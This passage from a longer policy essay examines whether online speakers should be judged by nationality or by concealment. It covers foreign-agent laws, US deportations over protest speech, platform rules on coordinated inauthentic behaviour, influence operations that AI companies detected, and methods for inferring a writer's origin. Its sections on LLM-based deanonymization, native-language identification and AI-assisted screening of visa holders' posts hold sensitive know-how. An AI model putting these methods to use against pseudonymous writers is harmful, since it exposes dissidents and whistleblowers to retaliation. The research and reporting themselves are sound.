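Labeling speakers by country wouldn't stop foreigners from being heard, and in some cases it would help them. A Canadian who describes dying lakes in Ontario is more convincing when readers know she is Canadian. The principle that outsiders should be heard also doesn't excuse the operator in Lagos who poses as a Texan, because it only supports a right to be heard as an outsider. Readers might still skip anything labeled with a foreign country's name, and then the chance to speak would do outsiders little good. Whether readers would do this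 is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by country.

### Speaking without a name

In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some had her name on them, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school official complained, and the state elections commission fined her $100 under a law against anonymous campaign literature. She died before the case ended, and her husband continued it.

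The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in her favour in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Justice Stevens wrote that an author may have many reasons to stay anonymous, including fear of retaliation, and noted that the *Federalist Papers*, the essays urging Americans to ratify their Constitution, were published under the name "Publius". Ohio had argued that voters needed to know who wrote the leaflets. Stevens replied that a private citizen's name means little to a reader who doesn't know her, and that readers can see when a leaflet is anonymous and trust it less if they like. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that anonymity makes it easier to do wrong because nobody has to answer for it.

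Stevens's opinion is consistent with his defence of the notice rule in *Meese v. Keene*, because McIntyre was acting for herself, while the films' distributor was acting for a foreign government. The Court has continued to uphold disclosure rules for large campaign spending. So *McIntyre* gives little support to the secretly paid commentator, but it fits the exiled Iranian journalist well. Like McIntyre, the journalist writes independently and has reason to fear retaliation, and readers can see that the name is a pseudonym.

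A country label wouldn't stop the journalist from posting, but the Iranian government, which the journalist left Iran to escape, could see it too. The label would reveal more about a journalist in Iceland, which has a small Iranian community, than about one in Germany, which has a very large one. Someone trying to identify the journalist would combine the label with other clues, such as posting times or a remark about the weather.

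The label may also mislead the readers it is supposed to help. An Iranian journalist's account with "Netherlands" beside it looks like an impostor's, and supporters of the Iranian government could use the label to tell people that a foreigner is writing. To correct that impression, the journalist would have to explain when and how they left Iran, which would reveal more than the label did. A label showing citizenship would do them far less harm, since readers already know that an Iranian is writing.

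A platform could exempt people in danger, but it would have to either take their word, when the operator in Lagos could make the same claim, or ask them to prove who they are and keep the proof safe. Unless one of those options works, the disclosure reply fails for the journalist, because a person who stops writing out of fear has been silenced even though no rule told them to stop.

### What governments do with the category

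Russia's foreign-agent law began in 2012 as a disclosure rule. Non-profit groups that took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity" had to register as "foreign agents", a phrase that in Russian suggests spying. Officials compared the law to the American Foreign Agents Registration Act. Parliament later extended it to media outlets and then to individuals. Since December 2022 the authorities have only had to show "foreign influence", not foreign money. People and organisations on the register have to put a notice on what they publish, including social media posts.

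In 2021 the news site Meduza, which Russian journalists run from Latvia, lost most of its advertisers soon after the justice ministry listed it as a foreign agent. A disclosure rule needs a penalty for those who don't disclose, and that December the Russian Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, which had spent three decades documenting Soviet repression, for repeatedly leaving the foreign-agent notice off its material. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024) that the foreign-agent law violated freedom of expression and association.

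Georgia followed in 2024, when its parliament, despite large protests and a presidential veto, required media outlets and non-profit groups that got more than 20% of their funding from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". A defender of the American statute can fairly object that foreign funding doesn't prove foreign direction, and that a German foundation's grant to a Georgian election monitor doesn't make the monitor Germany's agent. But in 2025 Georgia's ruling party passed a second law, which carried prison terms of up to five years and which the party presented as a translation of the American one. Even a more careful definition depends on how prosecutors and courts apply it.

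The United States has also used its power over who may stay in the country against foreign speakers. In March 2025, Department of Homeland Security officials told intelligence analysts to look into non-citizens who had joined campus protests over Gaza. The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued, and Judge William Young held a nine-day trial. His *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025) describes how officials chose their targets. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that lists more than 5,000 people whom it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel or Jews. The analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 protesters. The State Department then decided whether to revoke a visa or, for a permanent resident, whether Secretary of State Marco Rubio should declare the person's presence harmful to American foreign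 policy.

Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, co-wrote an opinion piece criticising the university's president for rejecting student resolutions, some of them on divestment. AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) quotes the State Department memo that recommended revoking her visa. The memo acknowledged that DHS had provided no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or made any public statement supporting a terrorist organisation. John Armstrong, the senior consular official, wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation.

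The government made several arguments:

- Its witnesses denied that any policy of deporting people for their views existed, and its lawyers said that the professors' fears were self-inflicted.
- Congress has very broad power over immigration, so courts should accept any reason that is legitimate on its face. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952) the Supreme Court had let the government deport former members of the Communist Party.
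- Immigration law allows the Secretary of State to remove a non-citizen whose presence could seriously damage foreign policy, even over lawful speech, if he personally finds that a compelling interest is at stake.
- A visa is a privilege, and a country that would have refused someone at the border may change its mind later. Rubio made this point repeatedly in public.

Young ruled against the government in September 2025. He held that non-citizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens, though he acknowledged that the question is complex. He wrote that *Harisiades* rested on Congress's finding that a particular organisation advocated violent overthrow of the government, and that Congress had made no such finding about these protesters. The cases that gave officials the most discretion concerned people trying to enter the country, not people already living there.

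Young agreed with the government that it had no policy of deporting every pro-Palestinian non-citizen. But he found that officials had picked out a few people to frighten the rest, and that hardly anyone in the chain of approval had asked whether political speech could count as support for terrorism. One Harvard professor was frightened enough to cancel a trip to see his terminally ill brother. Young rejected the claim that the officials' public threats were a separate violation, because they had not aimed them at the plaintiffs' members in particular.

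In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* reported that he declined to issue a broad injunction and instead presumed that any change in a member's immigration status was retaliation, unless the government could show a proper reason. The appeals court suspended that presumption, which the plaintiffs had not asked for and don't defend, since they want an injunction. Both sides have finished their written arguments in the appeal and are waiting for a hearing date, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

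The process that Young described relied on website lists and human analysts. Another lawsuit, which three labour unions brought in New York, centres on the claim that the government uses AI to read visa holders' posts. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the State Department and DHS use AI and other automated tools to search for disfavoured opinions among people lawfully in the country. It cites a March 2025 Axios report of "AI-assisted reviews" covering tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. The unions say that members have deleted accounts and left union posts, and that some US citizens now keep quiet to protect relatives. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, reported that on 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the suit to proceed. He has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

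AI has removed a practical limit on searching foreigners' speech. Peter Hatch, who ran the DHS intelligence office, borrowed staff from counterterrorism and cyber units because, he testified, a small number of analysts would have needed six months to get through 5,000 names. At that rate, those analysts would need about 150 years to check the 1.5 million foreign students in the United States. A language model could read the students' public posts much faster, and the people harmed by its mistakes would be in no position to complain.

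The officials Young condemned for punishing opinions could threaten people with deportation only because those people were not citizens. Origin therefore mattered in his case, even though defenders of origin rules can say they are not to blame because they want a rule that ignores opinions. The government has used the same method on other subjects. Raymond (2026), in *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*, reported that in July a federal judge stopped the administration from enforcing a policy that exposed foreign researchers of online disinformation, including some who study foreign propaganda, to visa denials and deportation.

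The Russian citizen in Ohio faces the same danger as these students and researchers. A green card would not remove it, since two of the protesters whom DHS referred to the State Department, Mahmoud Khalil and Yunseo Chung, were permanent residents. Immigration officials already know who is a Russian citizen, but in 2025 they had no convenient way to find out which non-citizens had been speaking, so they turned to Canary Mission. A label showing citizenship beside every political post would have given them a list of those speakers. A location label like X's would show only "United States" and leave the Russian no worse off.

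## The case for judging concealment rather than nationality

Both camps have a complaint against the operator in Lagos who writes as a Texan. One wants voters to know when a speaker is foreign, and the other, which thinks foreigners deserve a hearing, has no reason to defend the disguise. A third camp therefore argues that AI companies and platforms should act when someone deceives an audience about who is speaking, whether the deceiver lives in St Petersburg or Houston, and should otherwise ignore nationality and opinion.

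### How platforms came to judge behaviour

In April 2018 Facebook removed pages and accounts belonging to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the company whose staff had posed as Americans in 2016. Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, wrote that it removed them "solely because they were controlled by the IRA". François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, describe how platforms soon moved away from this test, which works only when a company knows who controls an account.

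In July 2018 Facebook found 32 pages and accounts that it couldn't attribute to anyone. It removed them anyway, for "coordinated inauthentic behavior". The company's *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018) explains that people may not build networks of accounts to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing. Facebook could now remove such accounts before working out who was behind them.

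This did harm straight away. One of the pages, Resisters, was promoting a protest against a white supremacist rally in Washington. Facebook disabled the event and notified the 2,600 users who had shown interest, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook identifies ongoing political influence campaign* (2018). The known link to Russia was weak. An Internet Research Agency account had once shared one of the page's events, and the page had listed another of the agency's accounts as an administrator for seven minutes (Silverman, 2018). Real people who wanted to protest lost their event because of who might have created the page.

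Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, gave the fullest defence of the rule in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019). He wrote that most of what these campaigns post isn't provably false, and would be acceptable political talk if real supporters posted it. The deception lies in hiding the organisation behind a campaign, or in making it look more popular or trustworthy than it is. Foreign states were also a small part of the problem. Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018), in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, reported that most of the inauthentic activity they saw was spam, and that the usual motive was money.

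Yet nationality still mattered under the policy in Gleicher's post. It didn't decide whether someone had broken the rule, but it could increase the penalty, much as aggravating circumstances do in criminal law. If a foreign actor or any government was behind a deceptive network, Facebook would remove everything that the people and organisations responsible had on its platforms. For a domestic private campaign, it would normally remove only the accounts, pages and groups directly involved. A government that deceived its own citizens therefore also got the harsher treatment, which a rule against foreigners couldn't achieve.

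Camille François, then chief innovation officer at Graphika, gave researchers the vocabulary for these choices. Her *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) separates who is behind a campaign, what techniques they use and what their messages contain. In one of her examples, Twitter accounts spread news on 11 September 2014 of toxic fumes from a chemical incident in Louisiana. The content was a hoax, as officials soon realised. The behaviour was a set of seemingly unconnected accounts working together to imitate a spreading local panic. The actor was the Internet Research Agency, but the platforms and the US government took years to confirm that.

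François noticed that the American public mostly argued about actors, technology companies about behaviour, and governments about content. She didn't think behaviour alone was enough, and wrote that "each dimension matters". But the actors who worried her were people who knowingly run covert campaigns, foreign or domestic. She cited a Californian law that comes close to targeting concealment alone. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote, and exempts anyone who discloses the bot.

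A rule based on behaviour also works when the actor is misidentified. Twitter's public archive of influence operations included only those it could tie to a state, and in 2019 it had to change its attribution of 228 accounts from Russia to Venezuela, though the accounts were equally deceptive whichever country ran them.

The rule can also catch deception from friendly countries. Facebook removed a network of fake accounts run by people associated with the French military, which targeted audiences in Mali and the Central African Republic. François and douek report that the French government had meanwhile been emailing Facebook evidence of Russian disinformation in Africa. A company that policed only hostile states would have treated France as a helpful source and left the network alone.

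### What AI developers forbid

AI developers have borrowed this approach, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions nationality in its definition of influence operations. OpenAI defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics without revealing "the true identity or intentions" of those responsible. Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate public discourse with "intent to deceive, distort, or covertly influence" people, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination".

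Both wordings are looser than they look. Many honest advocates sign their names but don't disclose all their intentions, so OpenAI's wording, read literally, would cover a lot of ordinary politics. In Anthropic's version, "typically" means concealment is usual but not required, and "distort" could apply to a campaign whose sponsor everyone knows.

Anthropic's Usage Policy is more exact. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Its section on deceptive campaigns forbids hidden sponsorship, false origins, and fake accounts that mislead people about how many others hold a view or whether they are talking to a human. It also forbids networks of sites that pose as independent sources to fool search engines and AI systems.

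In 2024 Anthropic still forbade customers to promote any candidate, party or issue, even openly. It later replaced this blanket ban with limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*.

OpenAI has kept a wider ban. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits "foreign or domestic election interference", but it also stops everyone, including people who use their own names, from producing campaign messages at scale. A candidate for an Ohio city council, for example, can't use ChatGPT to write different versions of a fundraising email for teachers, farmers and retirees, even if the candidate checks and signs every one. OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That may be a good reason for the ban, but it is unrelated to who is speaking.

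### Five operations under each rule

Five of the influence operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 show where a nationality rule and a concealment rule lead to different judgments. The table applies each rule literally to Anthropic's findings.

| Operation | Rule against speakers located abroad | Rule against foreign-state direction | Rule against concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's fake news sites | Covers the sites aimed abroad, misses those aimed at France | Misses it | Covers it |
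| Istanbul firm's platform for Malaysia | Covers it | Misses it | Covers it |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Misses it | Covers it | Covers it |
| Russian state-media editing desks | Depends where each editor was | Covers it | Covers only the disguised parts |

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The bylines belonged to journalists who didn't exist, and more than 250 fake commenters on X helped spread the articles. LKM rewrote the same story with opposite ideological slants for different audiences. Its main targets were the United States, Brazil, the Democratic Republic of Congo and France. A rule based on location would have allowed the French part of the operation, though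 it deceived readers in the same way.

Anthropic found signs that someone with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda may have been paying the agency, but it couldn't identify any client and found no evidence that a government was in charge. The deception was clear without that information, because one agency was running what looked like 70 separate newsrooms. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of one another.

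The Istanbul firm, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a "military-grade" political platform with about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse. It used census data and voter records to exploit tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. A rule against foreigners would cover the Turkish firm, but a Malaysian customer could avoid it by hiring a firm in Kuala Lumpur. Anthropic's policy forbids building or selling such tools, so Anthropic can act against a supplier before any voter sees a post.

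No nationality rule would apply to the Kenyan case. One person had Claude write posts in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them sound spontaneous. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others said the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic found no sign of government involvement, and the posts reached no real audience, so this was a small offence. Still, a Kenyan who mistakes one marketer for 50 grateful customers is misled about who is speaking, as much as an American who reads the fake Texan's posts.

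In the Central African Republic, a rule based on location would have given the wrong result. The operator was a Russian speaker living in Bangui, the capital, so a country label would have supported the pretence that the operation was local. The operator produced daily scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, which the Russian mercenary group Wagner created and funded, according to the All Eyes On Wagner project. The operator also used Claude to write staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic tied the work to an influence unit that is thought to have come under Russian foreign intelligence in 2023. A rule based on citizenship would cover the operator but miss any local employees who did what their contracts demanded. A rule based on state direction gives the right result, but only after somebody has traced the chain of command, and in this case the tip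 came from outside investigators.

Russian state-media desks are the hardest case for a concealment rule, because anyone can easily find out that Russia funds RT and Sputnik. One of the four people Anthropic banned worked for a Russian state-owned outlet and used Claude for tickers, captions and voiceover scripts, which is what an openly Russian speaker would do. The others hid more. A contractor who wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service also supplied a supposedly independent Telegram channel, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova passed stories through several outlets so that one claim looked like several confirmations. All four tried to hide their identities, but hiding from Anthropic deceives a supplier, not an audience. A strict concealment rule would cover the Telegram channel and the chain of outlets, but not the captions. Banning the caption writer would need another justification,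 such as a rule against helping the Russian state.

### People with good reason to hide

The main objection to this position is that concealment is poor evidence of deception, because dissidents and whistleblowers also hide who they are, often with the same tools. The users OpenAI banned over the Burke Institute had asked ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian, and a nurse who wants to report her hospital might ask it to remove signs of her own writing style. Iranian propaganda officials reached Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, and an honest Iranian blogger would have to do the same.

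François argued in 2019 that banning anonymity would silence vulnerable people while doing little to stop a well-funded military or intelligence service. So a rule against concealment has to permit some kinds, and it needs a way to distinguish them from the kinds it forbids.

Scale is the weakest marker. An exiled journalist may have a million readers, while the Kenyan operator had none. Large numbers of people can also coordinate honestly. In September 2020 Facebook and Twitter acted against accounts associated with Turning Point Action, an American conservative group, after *The Washington Post* exposed a coordinated effort to post comments casting doubt on the election and playing down Covid-19. McGregor (2020) used the case in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* to ask what should count as such behavior. CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic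 behavior* quotes her as saying that enlisting supporters for such efforts is "a routine campaign practice". Ten thousand volunteers who each post once produce as many posts as one person posing as ten thousand people, but only the impersonation is fraud.

An invented person is a better marker of deception than a pseudonym, because a fake eyewitness gives readers a false reason to believe a report, while a pseudonym only withholds a name. In 2011 the blog *A Gay Girl in Damascus* won a wide following for its reports of life in Syria during the uprising. Its author turned out to be Tom MacMaster, an American man studying in Edinburgh. He worked alone, not for any state, and many of his readers shared his politics. When he wrote that armed men had abducted the blog's invented narrator, people campaigned for her release.

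One of Anthropic's cases involved real dissidents, in a network the company linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to him. The network also scraped more than 500 channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. The network's opposition to the Iranian government didn't make this less deceptive, and the people it deceived included Iranians who ran the same risks as the exiled journalist's sources.

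Some invented details are borderline. Suppose the journalist pretends to still live in Isfahan so that the police will look there. A literal reading of Anthropic's ban on fake personas that mislead people about their origin would cover this. A sensible reviewer would ask whether the false detail protects the writer or makes the report more convincing. Often it does both, since readers are more likely to believe a report on Isfahan from someone who lives there.

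Hidden payment separates real speakers less clearly than the imagined ones, of whom only the American commentator is secretly paid. A newsroom in exile may depend on a foreign grant and withhold the donor's name to protect colleagues at home, and Anthropic's ban on hiding sponsorship has no exception for this. It would be better to ask whether the funder decides what the newsroom publishes, but outsiders can rarely see that.

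A test for invented people needs to be paired with the payment test, because a sponsor can hire real people. Sandberg (2018), then Facebook's chief operating officer, testified to the Senate that the ban covered fake and authentic accounts that work together to mislead. But the company has said that its definition requires fake accounts, so a campaign that pays only real people could escape it. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes Russia's use of "authentic operators" in sub-Saharan Africa.

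A workable rule would therefore forbid inventing witnesses, inventing crowds and secretly directing speakers, but allow ordinary pseudonyms. Investigators could use the scale of the deception to help decide which cases to pursue. Nobody would have to judge whether a speaker was foreign or whether their views were right. The rule would still need exceptions for protective lies, and whoever grants them will sympathise more easily with some causes than with others.

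### Where opinion comes back in

Some harmful campaigns don't hide who is speaking. In 2021 Facebook shut down much of a German network that promoted the Querdenken conspiracy theory and fed resistance to pandemic restrictions. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) describes the decision as a move beyond the company's reliance on "inauthenticity". The new policy applied to groups that coordinate to spread misinformation or hate without breaking the rules on fake accounts, so Facebook was now judging what people said and what it led to.

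AI companies also have separate rules on disinformation. Anthropic's policy has a section that forbids misleading claims about people, events and laws, whoever makes them. The section is needed for cases like that of one person in rural Bangladesh, who used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. The main lie was the news itself, and a truthful byline wouldn't have corrected it. This case was easy to judge because the operator had written that "no one knows the news is fake". Claims about a politician's motives or a vaccine's risks can be much harder to judge.

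Content also affects which deceptions get attention. The Kenyan operator used the same method to advertise shops, and Anthropic's policy bans fake reviews as well as fake voters, but the company put the case in its report on influence operations because of the politics. That judgement is fairly mild because it concerns subject rather than viewpoint. A worse bias can enter when investigators choose where to look. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) names "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" as the groups whose abuses the company sets out to find. If investigators spend most of their time on a few governments, they will mostly catch those governments, even if the definition is neutral.

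The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020), calls defining coordination and inauthenticity "far from a value-free judgment call", because both come in degrees. Almost everyone online, for example, tries to look a little more popular than they are. In its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, Meta promises enforcement "agnostic of content or ideology", but outsiders can't check that promise without seeing the cases where the company chose not to act.

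A rule against concealment would still sometimes require investigators to find out where people are. They can show that one agency runs 70 supposedly separate newsrooms by comparing servers and publication times, without asking about nationality. But to show that a self-described Texan is lying about being in Texas, they have to establish that the account is run from somewhere else, such as Lagos.

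## How well AI systems can tell where a speaker is from

To show that a self-described Texan is writing from Lagos, an investigator needs evidence that a real Texan would be unlikely to leave behind. The evidence available depends on where the investigator works. A platform such as X can see a user's connection, app store and phone number. An AI developer can see the connection and everything the user types into the chatbot. A journalist usually has only the posts. These clues mostly concern location, and an investigator who had all of them would still learn little about the user's citizenship or who is paying them.

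### What each signal can show

An IP address shows where a connection enters the public internet, which is usually near the user. A VPN sends the connection through a server elsewhere, so the platform sees the server's country. X flags an account when it suspects a VPN, but the flag shows only that the location is doubtful. Among accounts claiming to be in the United States, Chuai and colleagues found the flag far more often on those that X placed abroad. Some of the owners were presumably foreigners hiding their location, while others may have been Americans at home whose VPN made them look foreign. X can also simply get the location wrong. Fortune (2025) noted that X had placed the American YouTuber Hank Green in Japan.

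Apple and Google assign each customer's app store to a country, and people change that country much less often than they change networks. The store therefore suggests where somebody set up their phone, which may not be where they are now. Our student in Berlin probably still uses the American store. The anti-Trump account that claimed to be in Charlotte while using the Nigerian store may well have been a fake, but a Nigerian who had just moved to Charlotte would look the same.

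A phone number shows which country issued it. Emigrants often keep their old numbers for years, and the Iranian propaganda officials whom Anthropic banned had signed up with foreign phone numbers.

Posting times can suggest a speaker's time zone. Paid staff tend to post during office hours and stop for weekends and public holidays, so a few weeks of timestamps can make a nine-to-five job in Texas look unlikely. But many countries are on the same time. Moscow, Istanbul and Nairobi match all year, and Lagos matches Berlin in winter, so we could not tell our operator from our student by when they post.

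The language of a user's prompts often reveals more than the language of their posts, because people tend to instruct a chatbot in the language they find easiest. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes the company banning users who wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and produced comments and cartoons against American trade policy. OpenAI said the users "likely" originated in China. It was right to hedge, because people in different countries can share a language. Singapore also uses Simplified Chinese, and Russian is the first language of millions of people outside Russia.

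Translation errors appear in the published text, so anyone can check them. A phrase that makes sense only in another language suggests that the writer, or the writer's translation software, started from that language, but it doesn't show where the writer was.

Finally, investigators look for links between accounts, such as shared servers, identical text or a habit of following one another. They usually start from a few accounts they are sure about and search for others that behave alike. *Beyond Content* (2026) describes TrollMagnifier, a tool that did this with Russian troll accounts on Reddit and achieved an F1 score of 97.8%. F1 combines the share of real trolls that a tool finds with the share of its accusations that are right. Links show that the same people probably run several accounts, but they show a country only if at least one of those accounts gives its location away, though one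 careless operator can reveal the location of a large network this way.

### The Burke Institute case

OpenAI had several of these signals when it investigated the International Burke Institute, and it concluded that the ChatGPT users promoting the institute were very likely in Russia. The most obvious innocent explanation for the signals is that the users were Russian speakers in Israel, where the institute says it operates and where more than a million people speak Russian.

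Prompts in Russian could equally well come from Russia or from Russian speakers in Israel. The users' VPNs are better evidence, because people in Russia need a VPN to reach ChatGPT and people in Israel don't. But plenty of Israelis use VPNs for other reasons, and OpenAI's report doesn't explain how the company located the users despite the VPNs. The users also told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. This is good evidence that they meant to conceal something, because someone who only wanted better English would just ask for that.

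The operators were less careful with the institute's website. One of its articles discussed "the Svetofor coalition" in Germany. Germans call an alliance of Social Democrats, Free Democrats and Greens an *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colors, red, yellow and green. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, and a German or English speaker would be very unlikely to use it. OpenAI inferred that software had translated the article from a Slavic original. ChatGPT had written social media posts for the campaign but not the website's articles, so the operators' request to hide their language did not affect this one.

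Links between accounts extended the case beyond the institute. One user wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. One of these channels, American Observer, posed as an American outlet and promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The summaries suggest to me that somebody who preferred to read Russian wanted to know how the channels were doing, but they don't show who that was.

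The strongest evidence of deception is that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copied, which has nothing to do with Russia. One came from the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank, but appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. One of its real authors was Kate Hooper, so somebody may have confused the two. The institute that published the copies also listed at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts as affiliates, and the Council reports that none of them had heard of it.

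In a reply published by The Jerusalem Post, the institute "strongly rejects" the accusation, made in *Le Monde* on the basis of OpenAI's findings, that it was a fake Israeli think tank with links to foreign information operations. It said that it works in Israel by choice, publishes original research and keeps an open library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". The food chemist's page contradicts the last claim.

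This evidence doesn't show who was paying or how the institute's possible representatives in Israel were involved. Anyone can confirm the copied articles and the fake experts, which is enough to apply a rule against concealment. But the evidence that the users were in Russia is mostly in OpenAI's own records, so a rule against foreigners would require everyone else to trust the company.

### What a text gives away

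People who can't see a company's records have to work from the text. The most accurate published method is from Uluslu and colleagues, and it estimates how probable a text would be if its writer's first language were Turkish, Japanese, and so on. They tested it on 900 essays from an English exam, 450 essays from a website for learners and 270 transcripts of spoken answers. They hid names, places, nationalities and words in other languages so that the model couldn't rely on obvious hints. The method was right for 96% of the exam essays, 92% of the learner essays and 84% of the transcripts. Guessing would have been right 11% of the time for the essays, which had nine candidate languages, and 17% for the transcripts, which had six. The computing for the whole study cost about $19.

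Those tests were easier than real investigations in several ways. Every writer was learning English, so the model only had to choose the writer's first language from a few options and never had to decide whether the writer was foreign. The samples were also long, averaging between 193 and 472 words. Accuracy often rose most between 50 and 150 words, and a standard post on X holds about 50 words at most. Such a test might not include our operator in Lagos, because English is Nigeria's official language and many Nigerians grow up speaking it.

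Many people also now have a chatbot tidy their English. In an earlier study, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, gave GPT-4o the same 450 learner essays after different amounts of editing:

| Version of the essay | First language identified correctly |
|---|---|
| As the learner wrote it | 88.9% |
| A human expert corrected only the errors | 85.1% |
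| An AI assistant corrected the grammar | 64.9% |
| An AI assistant rephrased the whole text | 28.7% |

Correcting errors alone made little difference, so the model must have been using something other than mistakes. The AI assistant in the third row had no instructions to disguise anyone, but it corrected errors and also smoothed the phrasing, as chatbots usually do. One Hindi speaker kept beginning sentences with "As we know", and the model classified the essay as a Hindi speaker's until the assistant rephrased it.

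When the clues were gone, GPT-4o often defaulted to Spanish, and Qwen, a Chinese model, defaulted to Chinese. The researchers suspect that each model associates ordinary learner English with whichever learners were most common in its training data. A tool that defaulted to Chinese would tend to attribute polished English by a Turk or an Italian to a Chinese speaker, which could be a damaging mistake in an investigation of foreign propaganda.

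Professional writing shows a similar change over a longer period. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained models to sort abstracts of language-technology papers into eight first-language groups, including American and British English. Their better model was right for 73% of papers published up to 2015, 65% of those from 2016 to 2022, and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, around the time machine translation improved. The model became much worse at recognising Japanese authors, but its accuracy for Chinese authors hardly changed. The researchers estimated each author's first language from names and workplaces, so some labels may be wrong.

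Models can also be misled by what writers say about themselves. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, added false clues about the writer's background to essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers, and told the models to ignore such clues. A misleading name and address cut the F1 score of one model, Llama 3.3, from 96.5 to 24.6. Removing names and places beforehand solved that problem, but a remark that played on a national stereotype still lowered the score to 28.3. The false clues hardly affected a more elaborate system, in which separate models examined grammar, vocabulary and other features before a final one decided, but that system was less accurate on essays without false clues, scoring about 74.

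Impostors make this kind of false statement, and the fake Texan's account consists entirely of them. Speakers can therefore hide their origin in text, and some do so without trying.

### From a text to a person

Identifying the person behind a pseudonym would also reveal their location, since a name usually leads to an employer and a city. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested how often AI systems can do this. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the names, links and usernames, and gave what remained to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, and did not name the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

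In a larger test, researchers looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set the system to answer only when it was very confident, so that 99% of its matches were right, and it still found 45% of the people. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1% at the same precision.

People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so Lermen and colleagues expect lower success against careful users. Their system relies mainly on what people reveal about their lives and interests, most of which would remain if someone corrected their English. It also depends on those details being true. An exiled journalist who mentions a real former university, profession and hobby gives the system useful clues, but an operator who invents a Texan's job and family supplies details that match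 nobody or the wrong person. I therefore expect this kind of search to work better against honest people with pseudonyms than against impostors, although the researchers didn't test impostors.

### Errors against people writing in a second language

Readers who think that trolls use chatbots may paste a suspicious post into an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a machine wrote it. These detectors don't measure origin, but they can misclassify foreigners' writing especially often. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reproduces these results.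 One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

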